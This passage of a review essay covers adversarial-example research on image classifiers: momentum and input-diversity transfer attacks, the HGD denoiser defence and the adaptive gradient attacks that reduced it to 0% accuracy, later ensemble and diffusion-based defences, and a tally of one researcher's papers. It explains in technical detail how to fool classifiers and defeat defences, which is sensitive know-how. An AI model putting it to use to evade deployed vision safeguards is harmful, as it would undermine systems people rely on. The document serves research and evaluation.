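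The finding about steps does not hold far beyond ten. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and tested them on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% after two steps and fell to 15.5% after twenty, and MI-FGSM's also declined with more steps. The effect of adding steps also depends on the target model. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested attacks that combined momentum with changes to the input. Going from ten steps to fifty raised success on undefended models by 6.9% on average, but on defended models one such attack's success rate rose and then fell.

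### Why momentum helps

Dong and colleagues think that I-FGSM gets stuck in poor local maxima of the loss. Around any image, a network may have small pockets where it gives a wrong answer and other networks do not. An attack that always follows the current gradient can climb into one of these pockets, while a steadier direction would carry it past. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between successive changes to the image, which is 1 when two changes point the same way, and found that it was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

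This measurement confirms that momentum steadies the attack, but it does not show that steadiness makes the examples transfer. The formula already implies the steadying effect. With μ = 1, the running sums at two successive steps share every gradient except the newest, so their signs will usually agree more often than those of two separate gradients. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) links large variation between steps to poorer transfer, and its remedy reduces that variation. But the remedy also changes the step sizes, so it does not isolate the effect of steadiness either.

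Some of the gain from momentum may come simply from changing the image more, a possibility Dong and colleagues mention in passing. Steps in a consistent direction add up to a larger total change. In the three-pixel example, I-FGSM left the second pixel where it began and MI-FGSM moved it by 3.2. Both attacks obeyed the same ε, but MI-FGSM used more of it. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), Tao, Long and colleagues compared the altered images with the originals using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images. With ε = 8, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM. Several attacks that transferred even better had distances above 50. Comparisons at equal ε therefore cannot rule out this explanation. Dong and colleagues' additional experiments, which limited the overall length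 of the change instead of the change per pixel, have the same problem, since steps that partly cancel out cover less distance.

According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024), the gradients that transfer best come from the first steps, when the image is still close to the original. Later gradients fit the surrogate model too closely. On this view, momentum helps because it keeps the early gradients in the sum. The paper's attack first collects extra gradients near the clean image, and gradients collected further away helped less.

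Later gradients must contribute as well as early ones. FGSM uses only the first gradient, and in the team's tests it fooled Inception v4 28.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% for MI-FGSM. Success also fell as μ rose above 1, where early gradients get more weight than later ones.

The sign rule does not reliably converge, even on simple problems, and another line of work tries to fix this. Tao, Dai and colleagues point out that moving every pixel by α is equivalent to an ordinary gradient step with step size $\alpha/|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the running sum for pixel $i$. This step size grows as the sum approaches zero, when it should shrink. In the 2025 paper, Tao and colleagues replaced the sign with a scaling rule that provably converges if the loss is concave. A deep network's loss generally isn't concave, but they argue that it may be close enough within such a small region. When attacks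 made on ResNet-34 were tested on Inception v3, the new rule raised the success rate from 36.8% to 38.4%. This small gain suggests that poor convergence is not the main thing that limits MI-FGSM.

Attacks that sample gradients around the current image have gained far more. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They conclude that examples transfer better when they lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the image make little difference. This suggests a more precise version of the team's first explanation, in which attacks should avoid narrow maxima, whether or not they are low. Momentum may then work as a form of sampling that needs no extra gradient computations, since it averages the gradients at points the attack has already visited.

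The explanation that has held up best is also the loosest, an analogy Dong and colleagues drew between making an adversarial example and training a model. The surrogates correspond to the training data, and fooling an unseen model corresponds to performing well on unseen data. Adding surrogates resembles adding training data, and I-FGSM's decline over many steps looks like overfitting. Dong and colleagues correctly predicted that other techniques for improving generalisation would also improve transfer. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, similarly compares varying the attacker's input images to augmenting training data.

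This kind of analogy suggests what to try, but not how much it will help. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports that targeted attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 had a success rate of 0.1% after 400 steps, with or without momentum. One possible explanation is that a single surrogate is like a training set with one example. That would fit Dong and colleagues' better results with six surrogates, though they also used a very large ε.

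### Input diversity

The first method to overtake the winning attack came directly from this analogy. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) borrowed data augmentation, which means training a model on randomly altered copies of its images so that it does not overfit. At each step, with a set probability, the attack resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros before computing the gradient. Several of the researchers had entered the 2017 contest as iyswim, with a defence that used the same two operations. The idea also resembled the random distortions in Sangxia Huang's runner-up attack.

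"Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity" tested input diversity and momentum separately and together, using 5,000 images and ε = 15. Adversarial images made with I-FGSM on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 14.8% of the time. Adding input diversity raised this to 35.5%, adding momentum raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%. These results independently confirm that momentum works and show that the two methods add to each other's effect.

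They then recreated part of the contest, using the Tsinghua team's eight surrogate models and settings and drawing ε from the contest's four values. They attacked the top three defences and three of the organisers' baselines. On average, MI-FGSM succeeded 66.4% of the time and the combined attack 73.0%.

These averages understate the improvement, because the three baselines were also among the surrogates and every attack fooled them at least 90% of the time. The three real defences give a clearer comparison:

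| Attack | TSAIL | iyswim | Anil Thomas | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 26.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 35.7% |
| Input diversity | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 51.4% |

Against these defences, momentum alone added 9 percentage points to I-FGSM's success rate, and input diversity alone added 16. Adding diversity to MI-FGSM helped most against iyswim, as one would expect, because both the attack and that defence randomly resize images. Against the Tsinghua team's own defence, momentum hardly helped, and the combined attack did slightly worse than diversity alone. Xie and colleagues could study the defences before attacking them, which no contestant could do. Even so, the best attack of October 2017 was surpassed within about a year.

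### Where MI-FGSM stands in 2026

MI-FGSM itself is now far behind the best attacks. Wang and colleagues made their adversarial examples on ResNet-50 with ε = 16 and ten steps, as Dong and colleagues had. They tested these on eight ordinary classifiers, four of which were transformers (a newer type of network), and on five defences, including HGD. Their published averages include ResNet-50, which nearly every attack fools, so the table below leaves it out and covers only the other twelve models.

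| Attack | What it adds | Average over twelve unseen targets | Success against HGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 28.7% | 8.8% |
| I-FGSM | Many small steps | 21.7% | 5.9% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 33.1% | 17.9% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 45.6% | 42.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from nearby points | 48.8% | 47.5% |
| MEF | A search for flat maxima | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations | 90.4% | 98.1% |

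Of the 26 other attacks that Wang and colleagues class as gradient-based, 20 had a higher average than MI-FGSM, one tied with it and five were lower. Three of those five came after MI-FGSM, including one built on Adam, a common optimiser for training networks. Wang and colleagues say unfair comparisons make some methods look like advances when they are not. MI-FGSM has become a weak baseline, which makes it easier for a new method to look like an advance. Momentum also makes little difference against a model with strong adversarial training. MI-FGSM fooled the one in this benchmark 40.6% of the time, and I-FGSM 39.7%.

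Stronger attacks usually take longer to run. In the 2025 timings by Tao and colleagues, I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds, MI-FGSM 20.9, and NCS, the best existing attack in their comparison, 288.4. Momentum remains attractive because it adds almost no running time. The Tsinghua entry had already used most of the time allowed in 2017, so an attack that took about fourteen times as long would have exceeded the contest's limit with the same eight surrogates.

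MI-FGSM has lasted better as a component of other attacks than as an attack on its own. Wang and colleagues used it as the default base for four of their other five families of attack, including those that transform the image or alter the surrogate, unless a method had its own way of updating the image. The high scores of many newer attacks therefore already include the contribution of momentum. Tao and colleagues measured that contribution in 2025 by removing momentum. With examples made on ResNet-34, ε = 8 and Inception v3 as the target, random resizing and padding succeeded 35.6% of the time without momentum and 54.9% with it. For Admix, an attack that blends in parts of other pictures, the figures were 37.9% and 63.0%. Momentum added 16 points to plain I-FGSM in the same study, so it helped these later methods at least as much as it helped I-FGSM.

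Simple ensembles also remain competitive. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an equal-weight ensemble of four surrogates averaged 66.8%, counting the surrogates among the targets. Only two of seven more elaborate ensemble methods did better, one of them by just 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues call equal weighting suboptimal, but their figures barely support that conclusion.

Researchers still use MI-FGSM routinely. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) includes it among seven attacks on medical imaging models, and *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) includes it among twelve baselines. *MAPE* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes one of the stronger attacks as built on MI-FGSM. When Tao, Dai and colleagues described the method in 2026, they still mentioned that it had won the 2017 contest, and they took their test images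 from the contest's dataset. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues give a Tsinghua affiliation. Because the method is so widely used, its reappearance in the Tsinghua group's later papers is only weak evidence that winning changed the group's direction.

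## How the winning defence works and why it failed when examined

The team's winning defence did not hold up as well as its attack. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) took first place in October 2017. By April 2018, two outside groups had cut its accuracy to 0%, using changes to the images no larger than the smallest limit set in the 2017 contest.

### How HGD works

A natural defence is to remove the perturbation before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Liao and colleagues did this with a U-net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again, with direct connections between stages of equal size. A plain autoencoder lacks those connections, so all the detail has to pass through the narrowest stage. Inception v3 correctly classified 76.7% of clean images on its own, 75.3% when they first went through the U-net and only 58.3% when they first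 went through an autoencoder.

The U-net does not redraw the image. It predicts the adversarial noise, which the defence then subtracts:

$$\hat{x} = x^{adv} - D(x^{adv})$$

Here $D$ is the denoiser and $\hat{x}$ the cleaned image. The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimise $\|\hat{x} - x\|_1$, the pixel-by-pixel difference between $\hat{x}$ and the clean image $x$. Liao and colleagues tried this first, testing it at ε = 16 on what they called a "white-box" set, whose examples were generated using Inception v3 itself, alone or together with other models. The U-net cut the average pixel error by more than 60%, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% with no defence.

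To find out why, they compared the classifier's response to the cleaned image with its response to the clean one, layer by layer:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

where $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$. The difference started small and grew at each layer. By the top layer it was close to that of the untreated adversarial image and much larger than that of an image with random noise. Liao and colleagues call this error amplification. It makes sense, because the attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the top of the network, and a weakened copy of it can still have much of that effect.

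HGD keeps the U-net and changes what it learns from. Training compares the classifier's high-level outputs instead of the pixels:

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1$$

Training updates only the denoiser and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. The feature-guided version uses the last convolutional layer, and the logit-guided version uses the logits. A label-guided version uses the classifier's ordinary loss, so unlike the other two, it needs labelled images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and at ε = 16.

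| Defence | Clean | "White-box" set | Black-box set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-trained U-net | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided HGD | 76.1% | 67.4% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided HGD | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |
| Label-guided HGD | 74.9% | 73.2% | 71.1% |

The black-box examples were made using Inception v4, which was not used to make any of the training examples. HGD beat ensemble adversarial training on both sets and needed much less training. It took at most 30 passes through 210,000 adversarial examples, made by applying seven attack set-ups to 30,000 photographs. Ensemble adversarial training took about 200 passes through all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 also protected a ResNet almost as well as one trained with that ResNet (71.7% and 72.9% on the "white-box"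 set).

The name "denoiser" is slightly misleading, because images cleaned by HGD contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images. When Liao and colleagues plotted the noise that HGD predicted against the real perturbation, the slope was above 1, so HGD overcorrected. They concluded that HGD works partly by removing the perturbation and partly by adding one of its own that makes the image easier to classify. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports similar behaviour in newer image-cleaning defences, which more often smooth or redirect a perturbation than restore the original image.

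For the contest, the team used the feature-guided version and averaged the logits of its four classifiers, which were a ResNet-152, a ResNeXt-101 and two public models from Tramèr and colleagues. The training examples came from 14 kinds of attack, all at ε = 16. Most were iterative attacks on several models at once, which strong entrants were likely to submit. The entry was also fast, taking about 50 seconds per batch compared with 122 for iyswim.

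### The attack through the whole pipeline

The examples in the "white-box" set came from attackers who computed gradients as if the denoiser did not exist. But a U-net is an ordinary differentiable network, so the denoiser and classifier together form one larger network, $f(x - D(x))$. An attacker with the weights can compute its gradient by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x J\bigl(f(x - D(x)), y\bigr) = \left(I - \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\hat{x}} J\bigl(f(\hat{x}), y\bigr)$$

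The factor in brackets describes how the denoiser alters any small change to the image. An attacker who includes it can choose changes that still mislead the classifier after denoising. The rest of the attack can be I-FGSM, usually in the variant called projected gradient descent, which starts from a random point near the image.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind ran this test in February 2018, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They first repeated the team's own kind of test, using examples made on the undefended classifier at ε = 2, and HGD kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. When they attacked the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They use the term "obscurity" for robustness that a defence appears to have only because the attack was too weak, and for HGD this was the full 75 points.

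The runner-up, iyswim's random resizing, did little better. Its accuracy fell from 36% to about 1% once the attack averaged gradients over many random resizings. But a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, kept 47% accuracy at ε = 8, and a second attack that did not use gradients found almost nothing the first had missed. Uesato and colleagues tested each idea separately, so they did not measure the full contest entry, in which two of the four classifiers had undergone adversarial training.

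In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini tested HGD in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used the code and trained models that the Tsinghua team had released, so the results could not be blamed on a faulty reimplementation. Standard projected gradient descent through the whole pipeline, with "no modification", cut accuracy to 0% at ε = 4 and produced any label they chose 100% of the time. The other defence they examined replaced random pixels with their neighbours, a step with no usable gradient, so they had to approximate it, which was not necessary for HGD.

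The team could have anticipated the problem. Liao and colleagues credit Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio with first proposing autoencoders as a defence, in 2014. As Uesato and colleagues point out, Gu and Rigazio had already found that an autoencoder and classifier together were more vulnerable to a white-box attacker than the classifier alone.

### The dispute over threat models

Liao and colleagues knew that their test was limited. In a footnote, they say that their "white-box" attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" under the definition Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017. They also argue that black-box defence is the more desirable goal because attackers are less likely to have the weights of a practical system. But in the abstract they say that HGD makes a model more robust to white-box attacks, without qualifying the term, so a reader who missed the footnote would have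 taken away a false claim.

Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attackers is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined such an attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defences could not stop even that. Any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence. Even a black-box attacker may know what kind of defence the target uses and lack only its exact parameters. Athalye and Carlini added that, in their experience, defences that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too.

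The team was right that black-box robustness is worth measuring separately. The contest's attackers were trying to win, yet they fooled HGD less than 5% of the time on average. Uesato and colleagues had just reduced its score to 0%, but they still describe it as real progress against black-box attacks. A white-box score of 0% also does not show how much a defence hinders an attacker who lacks the weights, since an undefended ImageNet classifier scores 0% too.

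The critics were right about what attackers would learn and do. One contest attack had already reduced HGD's accuracy to 11.8%, and once the team released its models, anyone could craft adversarial examples directly against HGD. Black-box attacks then improved, as Athalye and Carlini's experience suggested they would, and the best transfer attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues fooled HGD almost every time. The team's argument therefore justified the contest result, but not confidence in HGD against later attackers.

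It would be unfair to judge the 2017 paper entirely by later standards. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), published after the contest, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that anyone proposing a defence must attempt an adaptive attack on it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that almost no defence papers included such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020.

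Some later work still reports HGD's original figures without the criticism. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists its best performance as 72.2% on ImageNet and does not mention the white-box failure alongside it. The survey also lists PGD, the usual abbreviation for projected gradient descent, among the attacks HGD covers, although that attack reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%. The mistake may have arisen because Liao and colleagues, who tested FGSM and I-FGSM, used "PGD" for their pixel-guided denoiser.

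### Pang's defences and the 2020 re-examination

Tianyu Pang, a student on the winning team, was the first author of several defences the group published next. These defences changed how classifiers learn or work together instead of using the denoiser.

One of them started from the contest. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, cite HGD and the contest report as evidence that combining several strengthened networks works well in practice. They then identify a weakness in such ensembles. If each network trains separately, the networks may become so similar that an example made on one also fools the rest. Their remedy trains the networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels. For each network, they take the probabilities of all the wrong labels and scale them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors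 as the columns of a matrix $M$, diversity is

$$\mathbb{ED} = \det(M^{\top} M)$$

For two networks, this equals $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where θ is the angle between their vectors. If both correctly label a picture "bus" and give all their remaining probability to "cat", the diversity is 0, and a change that pushes one towards "cat" will probably push the other the same way. If one gives all its remaining probability to "cat" and the other to "ship", the diversity is 1. The training also rewards uncertainty in the ensemble's combined answer. Pang and colleagues prove that without this reward, the best solution is for every network to put all its probability on the true label, as it would be without the diversity term.

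Another defence replaced the usual training loss. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that the standard loss spreads a network's internal features too thinly for robust learning. They fix a centre $\mu_y$ for each class in advance, as far from the others as possible, and train the features $z$ to cluster around it by minimising $\frac{1}{2}\|z - \mu_y\|_2^2$. The classifier then picks the class whose centre is nearest. A further defence, Mixup Inference, blends the input with other images, classifies each blend and averages the results.

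Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen published defences in 2020 and broke all of them. Three were Pang's.

| Defence | Accuracy before the new attack | Accuracy after it | ε (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Class-centre loss | 24% | under 0.5% | about 8 |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 8 |

The ensemble lost most of its accuracy when the same attacks were run with larger steps and more iterations. Pang and colleagues had tested it with seven attacks, including MI-FGSM, but had run the main iterative ones for only ten steps of ε/10 each. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Restarts and a different type of attack removed the remaining accuracy. The team had used the same ten-step setting for MI-FGSM in the contest. Stopping early suits a transfer attack, which should not overfit the surrogate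 model. A white-box attack should overfit its target, so stopping early makes a defence look stronger than it is. The group may have kept the setting from the contest out of habit, although many other researchers used similar ones.

The class-centre loss failed for another reason. The network's top logit was near 0 and the others near −200, and with gaps that large the standard loss gives an attack little gradient to follow. Tramèr and colleagues instead pushed the features directly towards each wrong centre, which cut accuracy to under 0.5%. Pang and colleagues say that they had adapted their original attacks to the defence, but Tramèr and colleagues say that the paper contains no such analysis. The drop in accuracy shows that any changes made to the original attacks missed the obvious one.

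The argument over HGD returned with Mixup Inference. Its underlying adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without the blending. With it, Pang's team reported 63.4% against oblivious attackers and about 57% against adaptive ones. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their gradients and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, leaving almost no benefit. They objected to how much of the paper concerned oblivious attackers, since "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard".

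Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a distinct idea, all from papers at three leading conferences, and broke every one. Three were from the Tsinghua group, but that share partly reflects how much the group published and does not show that it was unusually careless.

### The turn to adversarial training

Eight months later, in October 2020, the group released *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, which Pang wrote with Dong, Su, Zhu and Xiao Yang. It examines settings that researchers often overlook when they compare adversarial training methods, and proposes no new defence.

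In *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from about 2021, Pang describes three teams that compared a method called TRADES with the standard form of adversarial training. The first and third teams found that TRADES was better, and the second found that it was worse. The second team had given the two methods different values of weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights. The values differed by a factor of only 2.5, but that was enough to reverse the ranking. A new defence could therefore look like an advance merely because its designers had tuned it better than the methods they compared it with.

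The slides also give the most direct explanation of why the group's emphasis changed. Pang lists adversarial training first among the areas where researchers had "converged after so many efforts", partly because it withstands adaptive attacks to some extent and "occupies top solutions in different adversarial competitions". But the change was incomplete. The slides still present the class-centre loss, under a heading about adaptive attacks, and the ensemble method, although Tramèr and colleagues had already broken both.

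### Diffusion classifiers

According to Pang's slides, progress in adversarial training had slowed since 2018. One suggested way forward was to purify images at test time with an additional model, the general idea behind HGD. The group returned to this idea with diffusion models, networks that learn to remove random noise from images and can also generate new ones.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, began by attacking another team's defence, DiffPure. DiffPure adds random noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they cut its accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. Part of the perturbation survived and misled the classifier, even though the diffusion model did not turn the image into one of another class. Liao and colleagues had run into much the same problem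 with their pixel-trained denoiser.

This time the group removed the separate classifier. Its Robust Diffusion Classifier adds noise $n$ to an image and has the diffusion model predict that noise once for each possible label $y$. The label with the smallest average error wins:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\ell_y(x)}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\ell_k(x)}}, \qquad \ell_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{n,t}\left[w_t\,\|n_\theta(x_t, t, y) - n\|_2^2\right]$$

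Here $x_t$ is the image at noise level $t$, $n_\theta$ is the model's prediction, and $w_t$ is a weight. HGD also predicted noise, but used the prediction to clean the image for another network.

On its own, this classifier reached only 35.94% accuracy under attack at ε = 8. Before classifying an image, Chen and colleagues therefore adjust it in five small steps, changing no pixel value by more than 8, to make it more likely under the diffusion model. The steps use a running sum of normalised gradients with a decay factor of 1, as the MI-FGSM attack does. Accuracy under attack rose to 75.67%, while the best adversarially trained network in their comparison reached 70.90%.

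They tested the defence far more thoroughly than the team had tested HGD, designing attacks for it and checking that its gradients were not misleadingly random. But computing exact gradients took so much memory that they could do it only for a version with one adjustment step. On that version, the exact attack left 69.53% accuracy, and one that needed less memory because it treated the adjustment as if it did nothing left 69.92%. Because the results were so close, they used the second attack on the five-step version. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this shortcut works much less well on diffusion-based purifiers, because they substantially change even clean images. The limit of 8 may keep the problem small for the Tsinghua method, but the 75.67% is less certain than a result from exact gradients would be.

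Later work on related defences gives reason for caution, because the first figures reported have often been too high. *ADBM* (2024) argues that the DiffPure test by Chen and colleagues used too few attack steps or random samples, so even the 44.53% figure for DiffPure was probably too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the measured accuracy of diffusion purification on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7% once the attacker and the defence used the same random numbers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports a fall from 46.0% to 17.3% for a classifier that another team had built on a diffusion model's features, and concludes that such features still need robust training to compete. None of these results comes from the Tsinghua classifier, whose gradients vary little from run to run.

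A mathematical guarantee avoids the problem because no later attack can overturn it. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved that versions of their classifier stay correct on over 70% of CIFAR-10 images under any change with a total length (the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each value) below 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This does not confirm the 75.67% figure, because the guarantee covers much smaller changes than the attacks above. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 out of 255 gives a length of about 1.74.

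### Whether criticism mattered more than the win

For the group's work on defences, outside criticism probably mattered more. The clearest sign is the change in how the group tested its work. In 2017 it tested HGD against attackers who ignored the denoiser. Two years later, its paper on the class-centre loss followed the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the contest's organisers, helped write those guidelines. In 2023 Chen and colleagues devoted a section to possible flaws in their own evaluation. They also listed HGD's paper among the purification defences and wrote that adaptive attacks can evade most of these. Dong and Zhu co-wrote both the 2023 paper and HGD's.

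The win had smaller effects on the group's later work. It gave Pang a reason to study ensembles, and MI-FGSM became one of the group's standard test attacks. But the later defences did not build on HGD's denoiser, which suggests that the win did not set their direction.

Pang favoured adversarial training because it resisted adaptive attacks, which was the critics' standard, and because it had done well in contests after 2017, including some in which adversarially trained models beat the group's own entries. This makes it hard to separate the influence of criticism from that of competition. Much of the field was also moving towards adversarial training, so the group might have changed course even if nobody had attacked HGD. The win also helped to bring about the criticism, since Uesato and colleagues looked for the strongest defences of each type and chose the contest's top two.

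## What the group published before and after the contest

Zhu's group was already working on adversarial examples when the 2017 contest, which it won in October, opened on 4 July. In June, Pang, Chao Du and Zhu had posted a paper on detecting them. In August, during the contest, Dong, Su, Zhu and Fan Bao posted a second paper, which used adversarial examples to study what neural networks learn.

### The papers of summer 2017

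Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, wanted a classifier to refuse to answer when an image looks suspicious. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving the true label a high probability. Theirs also makes it spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels. They measure the evenness by the entropy

$$-\sum_{i \neq \hat{y}} \hat{F}_i \log \hat{F}_i$$

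where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and the $\hat{F}_i$ are the other labels' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 80% and has two other labels to choose from. If it gives each of them 10%, the entropy is 0.69, the highest possible value. If it gives one 19% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.20.

To get an even spread, they train the network backwards. With $L$ labels, they minimise

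$$-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq y} \log F_i(x)$$

so the network learns to give the true label $y$ the lowest probability and the others equal shares. Reversing the sign of the logits then makes the true label the most likely. Clean images trained this way end up in narrow regions of the network's feature space, and the detector rejects any image whose features lie too far from those of the training images with the same label. An attacker now has to change the label and stay inside such a region, which takes a larger change to the image. Pang and colleagues report that a white-box attacker had to add noise that a person would notice.

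These details come from the version published in 2018, after Dong had become a co-author, so the June draft may have differed. If the draft already contained the entropy measure, one of the group's later ideas predates the win. The ensemble defence that Pang published in 2019 uses the same rescaled wrong-label probabilities to measure how much networks disagree. Pang cited the contest as evidence that ensembles work, but these probabilities, which are central to the method, probably came from the detection paper.

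The August paper, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), grew out of Dong's earlier work on explaining what networks have learned. Dong, Su and colleagues made 500,000 targeted adversarial images, ten for each picture in the ImageNet validation set. They attacked three networks together so that the images would transfer better to other networks. One neuron in the VGG-16 network responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. In adversarial images, it responded to various objects that the network had mistaken for birds and ignored actual birds. They concluded that such neurons do not really detect objects.

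Their remedy was adversarial training with an extra term in the loss:

$$\beta\,\|\phi(x) - \phi(x^{adv})\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the output of the last convolutional layer and β sets the weight of the term, which penalises the network for representing an image and its adversarial version differently. For ResNet-18, one of the networks, training raised accuracy on the adversarial set from 0.02% to 46.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 66.4% to 64.2%. The trained network was still far from robust, since FGSM with ε = 5 cut its accuracy to 3.6%.

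Both of the team's contest entries resemble this paper. The attack also used several models at once, and the feature-guided version of HGD also compares features at the last convolutional layer. The team may have brought these ideas to the contest, but the first development round was on 1 August, so work on the contest may equally have shaped the paper. The June paper is therefore better evidence of an interest independent of the contest.

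Liao, Liang and Hu had previously worked in medical imaging. Liao and colleagues had based the nodule detector in their contest-winning lung-scan system on a modified U-net, the type of network that HGD also uses. Their paper on the system does not discuss adversarial examples.

### Counting the papers

Dong's publication record is the best single guide to what followed, because Dong stayed at Tsinghua and kept working on robustness. The table counts Dong's papers, including co-written ones, by the year they appeared in a journal, conference or workshop. For 2023 onwards, it also draws on *Yinpeng Dong*, the entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, which lists papers up to early 2026. Each paper is counted once, under its main contribution as judged from its title, and journal versions of conference papers are counted separately. Physical-world attacks include those that use 3D objects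 or unusual camera angles.

The count excludes unpublished preprints, the two contest reports that Dong co-wrote with the organisers, and papers that use adversarial techniques mainly for another purpose, such as the August 2017 paper. The last column covers planted triggers, poisoned training data, privacy, and the safety of generative models.

| Year | Transfer attacks | Query attacks | Defences | Benchmarks | Physical-world attacks | All robustness | Other security and safety |
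|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Early 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
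| Total | 11 | 6 | 21 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 19 |

Someone else sorting the same titles would classify a few papers differently, but defences would almost certainly remain the largest group. Including defences that Pang published without Dong would widen their lead by one paper in each of 2018, 2019 and 2020. Transfer attacks make up fewer than a quarter of the papers. If the win had set the group's agenda, one might expect them to dominate, since two of the three contest tracks were for such attacks.

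The rise after 2021 partly reflects Dong's changing role. Dong finished the doctorate in January 2022 and began working with more students and outside groups. None of the 20 robustness papers from 2024 and 2025 lists Dong as first author.

The whole field was growing too, so a rising count after 2017 was not unusual. In slides from about 2021, Pang counted titles in a list of adversarial example papers that Nicholas Carlini maintains. The word "attack" appeared in 961 of them and "defense" or "defend" in 332. By then Dong had published seven papers on attacks and six on defences, by the count above. Dong's Tsinghua University staff profile lists more than 3,600 citations for the MI-FGSM paper. These are running totals, so they cannot show whether Dong's output grew faster than the field's in any given year.

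### Smoothing the gradient

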